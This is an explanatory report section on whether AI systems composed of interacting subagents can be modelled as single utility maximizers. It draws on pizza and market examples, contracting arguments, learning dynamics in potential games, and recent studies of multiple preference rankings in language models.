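Even if every training run settled a composite agent's subagents into the same arrangement, we would still want to predict what the whole system does when its options change. The simplest approach is to treat it as a single agent with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Anyone who knew this function could predict the system's choices without knowing about its subagents.

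Such a function exists for a finite set of outcomes only if the system's preferences don't go in circles, as they would if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The preferences must also be complete, which means that for any two outcomes the system either prefers one or is indifferent. A system made of several parts can easily meet the first condition and fail the second.

### A committee that keeps what it has

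*Why Not Subagents?*, by the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an example in which John and David share a pizza. Each has a numerical utility for each topping.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

They exchange their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both would exchange mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes exchanging either of those for anchovy, and David vetoes exchanging anchovy for either of them.

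No series of exchanges can bring the pair back to where it started, because every exchange leaves both of them better off. Yet no utility function describes their choices. If keeping what they have counts as indifference, anchovy must have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, although the pair prefers pepperoni.

Wentworth had argued some years earlier that markets are like this too. Suppose Alice's utility is 2 ln p + ln m and Bob's is ln p + 2 ln m, where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms each owns. Together they have 150 peppers and 150 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, an outsider can buy 15 mushrooms from this market for 10 peppers. If Bob owns nearly everything, nobody accepts that trade, but the outsider can make the opposite one and buy 10 peppers for 15 mushrooms.

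The market has the same goods in both cases, so no utility function over its total goods predicts both trades. We also need to know who owns what, which depends on past trades. Wentworth concluded that a system whose preferences are not circular but depend on history is best modelled as a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto. Subagents that have settled on an equilibrium fit this description fairly well, since no subagent will abandon it on its own.

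### Would capable subagents trade this dependence away?

Wentworth has since changed his mind. He credits Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with the objection that the members of such a committee are passing up gains and have a reason to sign a contract that captures them.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, they will get one offer of anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, one offer of pepperoni. With vetoes, they always keep what they have, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If both promise beforehand not to veto, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

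When the two starting points are not equally likely, the contract may need a random element. If the pair starts with anchovy three-quarters of the time, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. If instead John always gives up his veto and David gives his up with probability 1/3, they have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members have a reason to keep contracting as long as such gains remain, and that a committee with no such gains left acts like a single utility maximizer.

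Soares made a similar argument about markets. Once we describe outcomes by who owns what, the market's hidden memory becomes part of the outcome. But vetoes can still block gains. Suppose one offer takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off.

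Both arguments make strong assumptions about the parts. Alice and Bob must be able to make side payments or commit to a joint plan, and they must agree on a fair division. John and David must be able to bind themselves to a contract and agree on which one to sign. They must also expect the same offers or find bets that make up for the difference, and they may have to change the contract as they learn more. Soares accepted that many existing systems don't meet such conditions. For example, the organs of a body don't negotiate side payments in energy.

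Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the parts may not need this foresight if a designer, evolution, or SGD shapes their preferences in advance. Whether SGD would do so depends on what it optimizes. In Game B, training on the subagents' average payoff would have the same effect as a contract, but training each subagent on its own payoff would not.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that incomplete preferences need not lead to bad plans. The worry is that a system that prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but cannot compare either with anchovy, might trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. The paper proposes a choice rule to prevent this. The system looks ahead at every plan open to it, rules out those that are worse than another available plan, and breaks ties against plans that were worse than some earlier alternative. A system that follows this rule never carries out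 a plan it could have seen was worse than another, but it can still leave anchovy and pepperoni unranked.

The two positions are closer than they seem. In the example with equal starting chances, giving up both vetoes is better for both people than keeping them, so a planner following this rule would give them up too. It would act like a single maximizer there, but it would have no complete ranking from which we could predict its choices in other situations. If no new options appear, the rule never completes the ranking, however many choices the system makes. If new options appear, the number of options the system cannot compare limits how complete its ranking can become.

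### Which function does selection maximize?

The subagents in most of this report's models are simpler than John and David. These subagents adjust to their own payoffs and sometimes make mistakes. Could they still behave in the long run as if they were together maximizing one function?

When players use logit choice in a game with a potential function P, the composite agent acts like one utility maximizer, because the share of time the system spends in each state in the long run is proportional to exp(βP). *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) calls the state with the highest potential efficient, but that state need not have the highest total payoff. In Game B, the state with the highest potential is Down/Down, so an observer who inferred the system's goals from its long-run behaviour would conclude that it valued an outcome both players consider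 worse.

This result also requires the players to revise one at a time. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) shows what can happen when several revise at once. Suppose three players each place a job on one of two machines and want the load on their own machine to be as light as possible. The best arrangement puts two jobs on one machine and one on the other. The two players who share a machine lose nothing by moving, since the other machine would then also have two jobs. If both move at once, all three jobs end up on one machine. Every player then wants to move, and any combination of them may do so.

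These moves involve no mistakes, so in the long run the system spends some of its time in every arrangement, even the worst. With m machines and many jobs, the heaviest load can be almost m times as large as necessary. Gradient training normally updates all of a network's parameters in the same step, so we should be cautious about applying to it results that assume one revision at a time.

We can still describe the process as minimizing the total resistance of the trees used to find stochastically stable states. But that total depends on the learning rule and on who revises when, as well as on the payoffs. Calculating it amounts to solving for the long-run outcome, so calling it a utility function adds no predictions.

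Without an exact potential, even the order of the long-run outcomes can depend on something other than the subagents' preferences. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) shows that logit choice can then fail to select the state with the highest potential. In a small example of this, two subagents each choose X or Y and earn nothing unless they match.

| | Both choose X | Both choose Y | Selected by logit choice |
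| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original payoffs to Subagents 1 and 2 | 6 and 4 | 3 and 5 | X |
| Subagent 2's payoffs halved | 6 and 2 | 3 and 2.5 | Y |

The original game has a potential function, with a value of 6 at X/X and 5 at Y/Y. The subagent that loses less by deviating is more likely to end an equilibrium, and its loss is 4 at X/X and 3 at Y/Y. Halving Subagent 2's payoffs leaves its preferences unchanged, even among gambles, but makes its mistakes more common. The smaller loss from deviating falls to 2 at X/X and 2.5 at Y/Y, so Y/Y now persists in the long run, although X/X still has the higher total payoff and is still risk-dominant.

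Some learning rules select the outcomes with the highest total payoff. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies one in which each player is either content or discontent. Content players nearly always repeat their last action, while discontent players choose at random. After a change, a player becomes content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)), where u is the player's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and b measures how hard the player is to satisfy. If every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside the group, the stochastically stable outcomes are those with the highest total payoff.

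This works only if all the players follow the same rule. If one player uses a different b from the rest, the long-run outcome maximizes a weighted sum in which that player's weight is its b divided by the b the others share. Suppose one arrangement gives two subagents payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The first has the higher total. But if the second subagent is twice as hard to satisfy, meaning its b is twice the first's, its payoffs count double. The sums become 1.6 and 1.7, and learning selects the second arrangement.

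A subagent that stops learning can do more damage. In a prisoner's dilemma, Shah and Marden let one player cooperate every time. The other player settles on defecting, which gives a total payoff of 0.8 instead of the 1 from mutual cooperation. They prove that no rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs can withstand a player who never adapts in every game of this kind. A composite agent could therefore appear to maximize one function during training and stop doing so after developers freeze one of its parts.

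### When the payoffs change

A utility function is most useful if it still predicts behaviour in new conditions. Suppose two subagents have settled on Down/Down in Game B, and each subagent's payoff at Up/Up then rises from 5 to 7. The table shows the effect when they use logit choice at β = 5.

| | Up/Up pays 5 | Up/Up pays 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from deviating alone at Up/Up | 1 | 3 |
| Loss from deviating alone at Down/Down | 2 | 2 |
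| Risk-dominant strategy | Down | Up |
| Average wait to leave Up/Up | 300 choices | 6.5 million choices |
| Average wait to leave Down/Down | 44,000 choices | 44,000 choices |
| Long-run odds of Up/Up against Down/Down | 1 to 148 | 148 to 1 |

After the change, the potential function correctly identifies Up/Up as the long-run favourite. But the system still takes as long to leave Down/Down as before, because a subagent that tries Up alone still gets 0 instead of 2. Over the next 1,000 choices, the system has about a 2% chance of leaving. An identical system that began learning after the change, and happened to reach Up/Up first, will almost certainly still be at Up/Up.

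So two systems with the same parts, payoffs and learning rule can behave differently because of their pasts. A utility function over present outcomes would have to rank Down/Down higher for one system and Up/Up higher for the other. Giving both outcomes the same utility doesn't work either, because if exploration is rare enough, a system at either equilibrium also stays there when Up/Up pays only 5. Down/Down would then need the same utility as both versions of Up/Up, although both subagents prefer the version that pays 7. Down/Down has the same role as anchovy in the pizza example.

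We could also let the utility function depend on history. It could assign 1 to Down/Down after a past at Down/Down, 1 to Up/Up after a past at Up/Up, and 0 to everything else. This fits both systems, but a history-dependent function can fit any behaviour. With two possible outcomes in each of the last ten periods, there are 1,024 histories, and we can set the preferred outcome separately for each. Observing what the system does after 1,023 of them would therefore not help us predict what it does after the remaining one.

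A simpler version would use a utility function over present outcomes with a single penalty for switching, so the system would stay at Down/Down until the gain from moving exceeded the penalty. This also gives wrong predictions. Raising the payoff at Up/Up to 1,000 would not shorten the wait at Down/Down, because a subagent that moved alone would still lose 2. Raising the payoff of Up against Down from 0 to 3 would make the subagents leave almost immediately, even though the gain from moving together had not changed. To predict both results, we need a model with two subagents that each compare their own payoffs.

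Subagents that could make agreements would instead move to Up/Up together when it paid 7, and would already have done so when it paid 5, as in Newton's model of joint changes. Changing the payoffs could therefore help distinguish a composite agent whose parts only adjust to each other from one whose parts have learned to act together.

### Does training produce subagents?

All of this assumes that a trained network contains parts with goals of their own, and there are several hypotheses about why it might. A network that has to act quickly could plan both to fight and to flee in parallel, then use one plan as soon as it learns how strong the opponent is. If a network's tasks vary independently, training may find several small circuits more easily than one large one. A network that learns to predict people may also form models of people pursuing goals, and these models could influence its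 own behaviour.

Researchers could test the first hypothesis by giving only the network's last layer the fact that decides between two plans, then checking whether the earlier layers had prepared both. Finding both plans would not show that each served a different goal.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes a network mathematically as a group of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words. The network's probability for an outcome is the product of the subagents' probabilities for it, each raised to the power of that subagent's weight, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome.

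For example, suppose a network chooses among three words with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two equally weighted subagents with the distributions below would produce exactly these probabilities.

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subagent 1 | 71% | 21% | 7% |
| Subagent 2 | 26% | 32% | 42% |
| Network | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Many other pairs would work just as well. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be divided this way into any number of different subagents, from two upwards. So being able to divide a network's output this way is no evidence that training formed subagents. The researchers state that their results do not identify particular circuits or personas in a model.

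We also cannot use this description to determine whether a composite agent acts like one maximizer, because it assumes a form of the answer. In each context, the combined network has a single utility function, the weighted sum of the subagents' functions, and chooses among outcomes by the logit formula.

There is better evidence that training can produce several voices. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles for 250 steps, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model's written reasoning increasingly contained questions with answers and conflicts between viewpoints. By step 120, another model acting as a judge identified two distinct personas in the text.

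In a different model, strengthening an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation raised accuracy on these puzzles from 27% to 55%, so the conversational style seems to help with reasoning. But the voices in the trained model all received the same reward for the same answer. If they counted as players, that shared reward would be an exact potential function, and the usual conflict between the potential and the total payoff would disappear. The experiment gives no sign that the voices had conflicting goals.

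### Several rankings in one model

Another approach is to ask a model to choose between pairs of options and check whether one ranking explains its choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did this with seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks, which covered moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

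The models' choices often formed cycles. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Nearly every combination of model and task produced more such inconsistencies than a single ranking with random noise could. They remained even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. A mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice, often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

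The number of rankings varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five, while Gemma 4 31B needed one. The factual tasks often required several too. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 American cities by population in some of its rankings and 41st in another. Subagents with different values probably didn't cause that difference, so several rankings can reflect confusion. Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about the mechanism.

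Other results support a single ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one utility ranking per topic predicted an average of 94% of new choices by seven models. This can be consistent with the evidence against a single ranking, since a ranking can predict most choices while its errors still form a pattern. But the study also reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour, so a function that predicts survey answers may not predict what a model does.

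*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 12 sets of moral scenarios, which differed in severity and presentation order. No model's choices fitted a consistent ranking in all 12, but a single ranking fitted each model better than the alternatives did. No model seemed to draw from several rankings in most of its sets. This counts against the mixture explanation, at least for moral choices.

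### Training history and context

The survey experiments all used models with fixed weights, so any effect of scenario order comes from the prompt. Stochastic stability would instead apply to training that repeatedly moves the weights between arrangements. A model could have one stable arrangement in its weights and still respond inconsistently to different prompts. It could also give very consistent answers that another training run would have reversed.

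The example with changed payoffs suggests how to tell whether a convention is held in the weights or depends on the prompt. Researchers could train two copies of a system until they settled on different arrangements, then continue training both with the same new rewards, clearing the context before every test. If the copies still behaved differently, the difference would have to be in their weights. If clearing the context made them behave alike, their apparent conventions had depended on the prompt, as in the naming game.

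No experiment has yet identified subagents with separate payoffs inside a trained network and observed them settle on an equilibrium, so applying the results about games to a network's internal parts is an inference. It is most plausible for systems built from separate models with separate rewards, because we can observe each part's choices and payoffs directly. For a single network trained on one loss, researchers would first have to show that its parts respond to each other's behaviour in ways that the loss alone does not explain.
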